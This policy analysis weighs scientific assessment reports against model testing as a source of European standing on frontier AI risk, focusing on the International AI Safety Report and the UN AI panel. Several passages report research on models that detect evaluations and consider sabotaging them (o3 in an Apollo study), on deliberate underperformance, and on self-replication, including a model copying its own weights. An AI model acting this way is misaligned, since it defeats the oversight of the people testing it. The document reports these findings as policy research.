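# Scientific assessment reports as a source of European authority on frontier AI risk

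## What scientific assessments and model testing each offer a government

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts gather and weigh existing research for governments, usually without running new experiments. The best-known assessments are the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2023 governments have commissioned similar reports on artificial intelligence, including on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In model testing, by contrast, testers give a particular model tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. A government that wants to do this needs testing capacity: staff, computing power, methods and access to the model, preferably before the developer releases it (pre-release testing).

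Few governments have that capacity. In its first report, the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel, 2026) states that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The panel adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Most European governments are in that position. Yet Europeans sit on the UN panel, and Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. People disagree about how much diplomatic standing such work brings, meaning a government's ability to be heard and to affect outcomes when dealing with other states and AI developers.

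### One risk, assessed and tested

The UN panel's members used published research to assess the risk that a model detects when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. They cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, and another on models that underperform on purpose. From these they conclude that a model could hide a dangerous ability during a test, either on someone's instructions or without being told to. They also list other weaknesses of testing: companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests, and many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

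The Safety Report had reached much the same conclusion five months earlier. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), it found that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups were unconnected, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and its members cite the Safety Report. Assessors also record what nobody knows yet. For example, the UN panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop bioengineered agents, but that researchers still poorly understand the extent of the danger.

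A tester starts with a specific model. To study whether it notices tests, the tester might show it transcripts from both tests and ordinary use and count how often it sorts them correctly. To predict whether the model is being honest, the tester might train a classifier (a small sorting program) on its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Each method produces a new measurement, which applies only to that model and those tasks. The UN panel points out that when a company keeps its model closed, outsiders can use such a classifier only if the company grants them deeper access.

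Assessors can weigh only what somebody has already measured and disclosed, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Testing covers a narrower range of evidence than an assessment does. For example, the panel cites evidence that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Even a government with an excellent laboratory would miss this if it tested only in English.

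### Epistemic authority and epistemic communities

Epistemic authority means being believed and consulted on what is true, rather than having the power to command. The standard account of how experts acquire it between states is *Introduction*, political scientist Peter Haas's opening essay for a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*. It describes epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for telling good evidence from bad, and a policy project.

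Officials who face a complex technical problem often cannot tell where their country's interest lies, so they turn, often only after a crisis, to people who can explain the causes and the likely consequences of acting. The answers can change what officials want and how they pursue it, and officials in one state may then persuade those in another. Haas thought that this influence lasts to the extent that members of the community gain power within national administrations and international secretariats. Britain has this kind of power over the Safety Report, whose secretariat is housed in the British government's own testing body.

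Haas thought that how far states follow experts still depends heavily on how power is distributed internationally. He also thought that politics tends to settle the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps. The second point applies to AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine-learning conference organise consensus reports, identifies extreme risks as the area where AI experts disagree most sharply. It is therefore unclear whether frontier AI has one epistemic community in Haas's sense or several competing ones.

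Haas and the other contributors looked for experts' influence by comparing what a country's policymakers believed and did at different times, and by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Mai'a Davis Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most research since then had focused too narrowly on groups of scientists. That objection has some force for AI, where many of the people who know most about a given model are company engineers.

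### Why governments use some assessments and ignore others

David Cash and co-authors, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), found that efforts to bring science into decisions are more likely to work when they raise the credibility, relevance and legitimacy of the information at the same time. (Their own word for relevance is "salience".) Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a companion paper, define the terms:

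- Information is credible to people who find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- It is relevant if it bears on a choice that they actually face, and reaches them in time.
- It is legitimate if they believe that the process was unbiased and fair and took account of different parties' values, interests and circumstances.

All three are judgements that an audience makes, so officials in London may trust a report that officials in Nairobi reject. A report that falls below a minimum on any one of them tends to fail, however well it does on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for instance, addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries questioned the assessment process because it included so few of their own scientists.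 Fixing one problem can create another, since officials who take part in an assessment can steer it towards questions that matter to them, but their presence can make the science look biased.

Few officials can check technical claims themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that they instead judge credibility "by proxy", based on the procedure, who took part, and whether the organisations involved have been right before. A government without a laboratory can supply a sound procedure and respected people. It is less clear whether it can build a record of being right about frontier models without measuring any, and much of the disagreement about assessment and testing is over this question. The research may not settle it, because Cash and colleagues studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and in none of these does a handful of companies hold most of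 the important data.

### The institutions, and Britain's place among them

The AI Office, a European Commission body, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models and hosts the Safety Report's secretariat. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that their mandates overlap but that they are different kinds of body, since the AI Office is a regulator and AISI works with companies' proprietary information.

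The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that generally acts by consensus. It runs the Hiroshima framework on behalf of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part. The framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. The UN General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026.

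Britain is outside the EU but has the strongest government testing body in Europe, which complicates any claim about what Europe can do. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, writes in *AI Preparedness* that Britain has built substantial expertise through AISI, while continental Europe lags behind and the AI Office has a limited mandate, independence and budget. If the Safety Report brings Britain standing, the cause might be the report itself or AISI's testing. The EU also cannot count AISI's access to models as its own. It therefore helps to distinguish "the EU", meaning the Union's institutions and member states, from "Europe", which also includes Britain and Switzerland.

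### The 2024 proposal for two reports

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), an early and detailed plan for AI assessments, came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held with Oxford's Martin School in July 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues observed that progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation had required a shared scientific understanding, though this did not guarantee cooperation. They argued that no single institution could supply such an understanding for AI, because the requirements conflict. Governments accept a report more readily if many of them take part, but wide participation slows the work. Peer-reviewed sources are the most rigorous, but the latest facts about frontier models are often company secrets.

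They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a political one covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. Each edition could take several years. A separate body would publish a scientific report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text. Staff and advisers could overlap, and the UN could formally request the scientific report as an input, but neither should have to wait for the other.

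Finding a host for the scientific report was difficult. Pouget and colleagues compared the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. They rated only the OECD as strong on competence and only the Science Council as strong on global inclusiveness.

Both kinds of report now exist, but they match the 2024 plan only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second full edition, had more than 100 independent experts on its writing team. It still relies on a British secretariat, whereas Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent home in an international organisation. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026 and has promised another in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.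 Its members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over their text, rather than drafting it alongside governments.

### Three positions on whether assessment can replace testing

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has come closest to saying plainly that assessment is enough. In the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, a statement of February 2026, he promised insight that would enable all member states, "regardless of their technological capacity, to engage on an equal footing". UN News (2026) similarly described the aim as letting countries act with the same clarity whatever their AI capacity. Guterres did not say that governments could do without testing, but that stronger claim is easy to argue for. Developers and a few institutes already test frontier models, and one more tester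 may add little. It is harder to find an interpretation of the results that governments in Delhi, Brasília and Beijing would all accept. A broad panel could supply one, and a European government could contribute just by providing some experts' time. The IPCC is the obvious precedent, since it draws together models that other people have built.

The IPCC is an imperfect precedent because AI developers, unlike climate modellers, sell the systems being assessed. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of an IPCC for AI risk, but the workshop report warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their systems' risks conservatively. A panel also has to earn its legitimacy. A week after the UN panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary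 Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. If they are right, the legitimacy that is supposed to make up for the lack of a laboratory is in doubt.

CFG argues the opposite for Europe, writing that "technical credibility requires genuine research capability". It accepts that Europe is unlikely to build frontier models that compete with the best American and Chinese ones, but thinks this makes a deep understanding of such models more necessary. Without independent research at the frontier, it argues, Europe cannot verify what foreign developers claim about safety or identify risks before they materialise. CFG wants public money for safety research, government salaries close to those in industry, and a jointly governed laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Applied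 to assessment reports, the argument is that experts who have never worked with a frontier model can only pass on what its developer chose to publish, and that other governments will come to see this.

CFG attributes influence to the size of the EU's market as well as to laboratories, and notes that most leading AI companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. It compares Europe's possible role to its part in the International Atomic Energy Agency, where others rely on Europe even though it does not have the largest nuclear stockpile. This comparison supports the case for laboratories better than the case for assessment reports, because the agency sends inspectors to examine nuclear material.

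The UN panel's members come close to a third view, that assessment and testing work only together. They offer their report as a shared evidence base for every government, but they also warn that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to shape governance frameworks and influence emerging global standards. They suggest that countries build national and regional safety institutes. That warning is hard to reconcile with the equal footing that Guterres had promised. Pouget and colleagues had already given a practical reason for combining assessment and testing. They wrote that AISI's knowledgeable secretariat was "a significant boon" to the Safety Report and that the UN would find it difficult to replicate.

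Researchers who start from the testing side have reached a similar view. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) singles out scientific consensus-building as promising work for such institutes, but identifies legitimacy as an unsolved problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a recommendation from Oxford researchers that the institutes write regular joint reports. However, almost any mixed result seems to fit this view. To make it more definite, its holders must also claim that testing is not enough without a broad report to support it. This would mean, for example, that AISI's results would carry less weight abroad if the Safety Report did not exist.

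### Four signs of standing

Four signs indicate that a government or institution has gained standing from its work on AI risk:

- Others adopt its terms and findings, for example when lawmakers elsewhere copy a definition.
- It has a say over the agenda, and helps to decide which risks a summit or a panel takes up.
- It gets access to models and information that the public does not have.
- Others change their conduct because of what it found, as when a developer delays a release or a state alters its policy.

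Some signs of epistemic authority are harder to obtain than others. A government can cite a report with almost no effort, while a developer that opens an unreleased model to outsiders gives up time and some secrecy. Changed conduct is the strongest sign but the hardest to trace to a cause, and Haas's comparisons over time and between countries help with this. If a company hands over documents because EU law obliges it to, its compliance is not evidence of epistemic authority, because the company is responding to the power to command.

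| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment can replace testing | A body with no testing capacity shows all four signs, including access and changed conduct | Such bodies collect citations, while developers refuse them access and carry on as before |
| Credibility needs hands-on research | Access and influence go to governments that test, and officials discount reports by people who do not | A body that runs no tests, and has no testers behind it, changes what a developer or a major state does |
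| Each works only with the other | Standing is greatest where testers support a broad report, and drops where either is missing | Testers show all four signs without a shared report, or assessors show them without testers |

The AI reports are at most a few years old, so states have had little time to change their policies in response. The assessments of acid rain and ozone provide a longer record, because governments had decades to respond to them.

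## The International AI Safety Report and who writes it

In November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where thirty countries agreed to support an independent international report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain, as host, then commissioned Bengio to deliver it, with a secretariat inside the body now called AISI.

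Each edition has appeared shortly before a summit. Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) had 75 contributors and came out in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and preceded the Paris summit of February 2025. Bengio's team issued two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025. The November update, on technical safeguards and risk management, is available as the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in Delhi.

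Britain's role as host was supposed to be temporary. In January 2025 the UK government said it would keep the secretariat until a long-term international home was agreed, and that talks at the UN and among the AI safety institutes would inform the choice. AISI was still running the secretariat in 2026, with a smaller team at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec where Bengio works. The British government has promised further reports on a dedicated website, without giving a date for a third edition.

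### How an edition is made

The British government published rules for the first report in February 2024, as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second edition. Put together, the steps are these:

1. The chair sets the scope and picks the writers and senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on whom to choose.
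2. The writers draft their sections from existing research, and outside specialists read the early drafts.
3. A full draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, on which each participating country or organisation has one nominee. It also goes to the senior advisers and to reviewers from companies and civil society.
4. The writers and the chair decide which comments to accept.
5. Panel members see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can ask for a note of their view in the published text.

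No government approves the text. The panel gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition, and when its members cannot agree, the chair decides. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes the summaries awkward for them to disown.

A nominating state therefore has only modest influence. It can press for topics at the start, and Bengio thanked the panel in 2024 for helping to shape the scope of the interim version. It can also comment on drafts, put a disagreement on record, or withdraw its nominee, but it cannot strike out a sentence. In early 2024, the UK government's *Global experts to contribute to international AI Safety Report* had made the arrangement sound grander, promising that talent from 30 nations would "drive forward" the first edition.

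The right to dissent has rarely been used. The interim version has a page of differing views with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was so negative that policymakers might conclude nothing they did would help. He also saw a significant omission in the lack of attention to human rights assessments, which try to catch harms before a system is built or deployed. Neither full edition has such a page.

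Under the terms in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, panel members also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. A government thus gains an official or adviser who has read the drafts and can explain them to ministers. This may be more useful to a small administration than the chance to change a paragraph.

Britain has much more influence over the report than any other state. It chose the chair, and under the 2024 rules its officials help to recruit the writers, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. The UK government maintains that neither governments nor companies influenced the content of the 2025 edition. Bengio and his writers had the last word, and he has said that their complete independence mattered to him. But the officials who organise the comments and advise on recruitment have opportunities to shape the report that a nominee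 from Spain or Kenya lacks.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, but then invited their evidence on the grounds that they drive most advances and publish much of the research on risk. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Italian developer Domyn also reviewed it, but Mistral, the best-known developer in the EU, did not. The Chinese company Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 edition.

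### Where the writers work

The table below places each writer in the country where their listed institution has its main office, regardless of nationality. It includes lead writers, chapter leads and the scientific lead of the earlier versions, but not Bengio. For 2026, two independent researchers and one at Telic Research, which has no obvious national base, appear as unplaced.

| Location of institution | Interim version, 2024 | First edition, 2025 | Second edition, 2026 |
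|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Britain | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unplaced | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 30 | 33 |

The share of the report's writers who were at EU institutions rose from one in 17 to about one in seven. Britain gained far more, and by 2026 it had as many writers as the United States.

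The five writers at EU institutions held unusually senior posts in 2026. Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national computing institute, was one of the two lead writers. Two of the three chapter leads were Maksym Andriushchenko, of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, and Malcolm Murray, of SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris. The other two writers were Philip Fox, of the KIRA Center in Berlin, and Lucia Velasco, of Maastricht University. There was some precedent, since Daniel Privitera, also of the KIRA Center, had been lead writer of the interim version and the first edition.

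None of these people represents the EU, because the chair appoints the writers and no government can send one. Their presence shows that European institutes employ people whom Bengio trusts to summarise the field. Working on the report also gives them detailed knowledge of the evidence, which European governments can later draw on.

Nine of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 report work at institutions in the United States, four in the EU, four in Britain, two in China, and one each in Canada, Brazil and Chile. The remaining two belong to the engineering association IEEE and a group called AI Collaborative, which are hard to assign to a country. The EU's four are Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), Susan Leavy (Dublin), Bernhard Schölkopf (Tübingen) and Gaël Varoquaux (Inria). All four also advised on the 2025 edition, which had 32 advisers. Counting by institution leaves out some Europeans, such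 as Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who counts as American because she is at Stanford.

### The EU's seats on the advisory panel

The EU and six of its member states have nominees of their own. In July 2025 they were:

| Nominated by | Nominee | Post |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Juha Heikkilä | Adviser for AI, AI Office |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | National coordinator for AI |
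| Germany | Antonio Krüger | Chief executive, German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Deputy director general, Research Ireland |
| Italy | Andrea Monti | Legal expert for the undersecretary for digital transformation |
| Netherlands | Haroon Sheikh | Senior research fellow, Scientific Council for Government Policy |
| Spain | Nuria Oliver | Director, ELLIS Alicante |

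The 2026 edition lists J. Collas and A. McLysaght, probably the new French and Irish nominees, in place of Avrin and Seoighe. The EU and its members therefore held seven of the panel's 32 seats, or nine counting Britain and Switzerland.

That is a large share for a bloc with few frontier developers. But the panel does not vote, so seven nominees have more influence than one only if they bring different expertise or all press the same point. The nominees include computer scientists, officials and lawyers. Heikkilä's place may be the most useful to the EU, because he works for the regulator that supervises the models under discussion.

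### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration, and the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition dropped all six and added sections on human autonomy and on how societies can become more resilient to AI's harms.

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope, after extensive consultation, to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their reasons are that the evidence on these risks is especially uncertain, which makes careful analysis more valuable, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, look at the broader effects. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's closing statement, which singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity. But the declaration also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the mandate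 could have supported a broader scope.

The omitted subjects are important in EU law. Privacy has been central to European regulation for decades. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and document energy use, and much of the rest of the law concerns discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. Seoighe asked in 2024 for more on rights, but the 2026 edition covered less. That edition has no page of dissenting views, so outsiders cannot tell whether the EU's nominees objected or were content to leave these subjects to others.

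The change had some benefit for the EU, because the AI Office has special powers over the most capable models, and the risks that justify those powers are close to what Bengio and colleagues call emerging risks. The AI Act calls them "systemic risks". The 2026 glossary, however, uses that term for risks, such as job losses, that arise when AI changes people's behaviour, organisations or society. The glossary includes a note that the AI Act defines the term differently, as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so the writers knew the EU's definition and chose another. A European official who uses the report must translate between the two definitions.

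### The American refusal

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition, and Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, still held the seat in July 2025. By February 2026 the country was no longer on the list of nominators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 29 nations, down from 30 a year earlier.

Bengio confirmed when the report was published that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not explain why. The government may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments more generally, as it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

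The refusal had little practical effect. A third of the writers still worked at American institutions, and the leading American developers still reviewed the draft. The US government also could not delay publication, because the report does not require government approval. A determined government can cause such delays when the IPCC needs line-by-line approval.

The diplomatic loss was greater. Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government is best placed to act on the report's findings, and it now has less reason to treat them as its own. European governments still backed the report, but it had a weaker claim to represent everyone who matters.

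### Use by lawmakers and regulators

The clearest example of lawmakers using the report comes from California. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Critics of such measures argued that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation. In their analysis of the bill, Assembly committee staff answered with a passage from the Safety Report on what Bengio and his writers call the "evidence dilemma": governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

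Legislators took an argument for acting from the Safety Report, but most of their ideas about what to do came from the Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy. They credit the California report, along with testimony from their own hearings, in the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). The bill's author also said in a California Senate press release that the bill drew on the report's recommendations. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), which wrote the report, lists Bengio among the reviewers of its draft.

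The case that the report influenced China is weaker. Chinese experts have taken part from the beginning. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has sat on the panel since 2024, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has written for all three versions. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document from a national standards committee, covers some of the same dangers, including misuse for weapons and loss of human control. But this overlap doesn't show that officials borrowed from the Safety Report, because the categories could also have come from Chinese researchers' own work or from the Bletchley Declaration, which China had already signed and which names misuse and control as risks.

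The report is connected to EU regulation mainly through the people who worked on it. In 2024 the AI Office chose Bengio to chair one of the working groups that drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI, with Privitera as a vice-chair. Schaake chaired another. Some of the report's senior figures thus wrote rules that developers would later sign, which gave its evidence a direct route into European regulation. But the report's effect can't be separated from that of these people, who would have brought the same knowledge anyway.

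The report also overlaps with the panel of independent experts that advises the Commission on AI, whose chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. The Commission called a special meeting of this panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which models escaped control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Every version of the Safety Report has had a section on loss of control. But by October 2026 the Commission had real incidents to worry about, and it would probably have called the meeting even without the report.

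### Criticisms of the report

Seoighe's complaint about tone carries some weight because it came from inside the process. Bengio's team could fairly reply that the interim version repeatedly calls the future of AI a matter of choice, and that its purpose was to identify risks and ways to reduce them. Seoighe had acknowledged the first point but still found the overall impression bleak. The later editions include more about benefits near the start but still focus on risk.

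Bengio, the chair, has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has the same concern. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears. A reader who agrees with LeCun might also reasonably ask whether Bengio can be neutral, since he chooses the writers and has the last word on the text.

The British rules partly answer this by requiring the report to state where experts disagree and why. The interim version described a disagreement over the pace of progress, with some experts thinking a slowdown by far the most likely outcome and others thinking extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Bengio has also included prominent sceptics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. Kapoor was a writer and Narayanan a senior adviser for both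 full editions. Their participation makes a one-sided report less likely, but it depends on the chair's judgement, and the rules give a sceptical government no way to insist that sceptics be included.

Keeping the report current is a harder problem. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front describing one result as a breakthrough that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the team wrote the risk assessments.

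The Key Updates were a sensible response, and few assessment bodies could have produced two in a year, but the report still went out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the best models were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A minister relying on the latest edition at that point would have had a badly outdated picture of AI abilities, although the edition's account of how developers manage risk has probably aged better.

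Critics can also question Britain's role as host. The British government holds the copyright, and the secretariat is part of a body whose main work is testing models. Pouget and colleagues wanted this kind of report to be hosted internationally. But the British arrangement has produced three versions of the report in just over two years, and officials with technical knowledge help to run it. An international organisation might have taken that long to agree on the panel's membership.

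### How much standing the report brings

Of the four signs of standing, the Safety Report is strongest on the adoption of its terms and findings. Its most successful idea is the evidence dilemma. Committee staff in Sacramento used it, and the UN panel's July 2026 statement contained much the same argument, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The California case is better evidence of the report's standing because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, whereas the committee's staff had no such tie to the report and picked the passage because it helped them answer an objection.

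The report has a regular place at summits but does not seem to set their agenda. The meetings began as a "Safety" summit at Bletchley and became an "Action" summit in Paris and an "Impact" summit in Delhi, as host governments gave more attention to growth and access. Ministers from the host countries write forewords to the report, and in 2026 India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to stress inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. The busiest diplomacy of 2026 took place elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts how the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies together with national leaders at Évian, and how the UN gathered its 193 members in Geneva to discuss a report by its own panel.

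There is little sign that the Safety Report gives its writers special access to AI companies. When o3 appeared, Bengio was chairing a report backed by 30 governments, but he still had to rely on the results OpenAI had announced, and he noted that there was no public information about how the model performed on real-world tasks. AISI does get access to unreleased models, but as a tester, and none of the report's 33 writers in 2026 listed it as their institution. The companies have the clearest privilege in the process, since they read the draft before the public does.

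It is even harder to find a developer or state that changed its conduct because of the report. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Many of them had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, where Bengio presented the interim version. His findings may have made the request easier to justify, but it came from the British and South Korean governments. The only state that clearly changed its conduct after the 2025 edition was the United States, which withdrew.

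Britain and Bengio hold most of what standing the report has brought. Britain started the series and runs the secretariat, and 29 nations still send nominees to the project. Britain also had a testing body throughout, so its experience cannot show whether a government without one would have attracted the same support. The EU has good writers, seven panel seats and a regulator who reads the drafts, but it has not kept its concerns in scope or its definition of systemic risk in the glossary.

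A government can influence the report most by running its secretariat, and Britain has said it is willing to give up that role. An EU institution could ask to take over, but it would have to find staff who understand frontier models well enough to help the writers, and it would not have AISI's testers nearby.

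## Who produces the evidence that the Safety Report relies on

The Safety Report takes its measurements from other people's studies. In the 2026 edition's sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, most references are to academic papers, but many of the newest figures come from AI companies. These sections cite British government testers fairly often but seldom cite EU institutions.

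### Four findings and the studies behind them

The executive summary gives one figure on cyberattacks, that an AI agent in a competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The figure comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, concluded in 2025. The organisers planted these vulnerabilities, and the finalists' AI systems searched for them with the help of conventional security tools. Teams entered their own systems, so nobody needed a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

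The Safety Report seems to confuse two competitions. The body of the section says that one system in DARPA's competition found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had introduced. The key points add that this put the system in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. But DARPA's finalists all competed with AI systems, so the ranking probably comes from another contest. The apparent error was published even though more than 100 experts contributed to the edition.

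Another figure in the same section has a single source, Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Outsiders cannot inspect the usage records on which the report is presumably based. Google's claim that its Big Sleep agent helped to find a critical flaw in a widely used database engine is easier to check, because the US National Vulnerability Database has an entry for the flaw. The entry confirms that the flaw existed, but not how Google found it.

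The Safety Report's evidence on biological weapons includes a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. On this test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. An outside group can run a test like this on any model it can query. But the test measures what a model knows, and a beginner with the model's help might still fail in the laboratory.

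Uplift studies come closer to answering that question by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Experiments on real weapons could break national laws or treaties, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent study from Anthropic's own document on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. The section does not give the size of the effect, and outsiders cannot readily repeat the study because they would need the same models with the safeguards removed. Earlier studies by OpenAI and by RAND, an American research institute, found small effects or none. The case that AI now helps beginners in practice therefore depends heavily on one company's experiment.

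The finding that models can tell tests from real use draws on a wider range of sources: Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's on GPT-5, an AISI study, the paper by Needham and colleagues that the UN panel also used, and a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation from London. This last study supplies the section's only direct illustration. The researchers gave o3 questions from a test of dangerous abilities and told it that high scores might have consequences, such as the removal of some of those abilities. In its written reasoning, o3 considered whether this was a test and whether to sabotage its answers. OpenAI does not show ordinary users o3's full reasoning, so Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation to see it.

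Several groups using different methods thus agree that models sometimes recognise tests. But the section gives no figure for how often any model does this, so a reader cannot tell whether the problem makes a few test results unreliable or most of them.

The Safety Report's main finding on loss of control is that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently. Some of the best evidence comes from AISI. Its researchers divided self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new machines, into separate tasks and tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on them. Both models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at other steps. For instance, models could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks. In another laboratory study, however, a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own.

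METR, an American non-profit that tests models, found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI and METR both work outside the AI companies, so governments have more reason to believe their reassurances than a developer's. Without such testers, the Safety Report would have a much weaker basis for telling ministers that they still have time.

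### Who published the references

The reference list has an asterisk beside any paper that a for-profit AI company published, or whose authors mostly work for one. The table below counts the entries cited in three sections, counting each entry once per section. All entries with an asterisk are in the top row, and the rest are grouped by the publisher they name. Papers whose entries name no institution are in the last row, even if their authors work for a government or a non-profit.

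| Publisher | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical risks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, marked with an asterisk | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Government or intergovernmental body | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Think tank, non-profit or industry association | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Everything else, mostly academic papers | 41 | 50 | 59 |
| Total | 92 | 81 | 81 |

Companies account for about a third of the entries on cyberattacks and less than a quarter of those in the other two sections. About half of the 32 company entries on cyberattacks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the others come from Microsoft or security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. None comes from a company headquartered in the EU.

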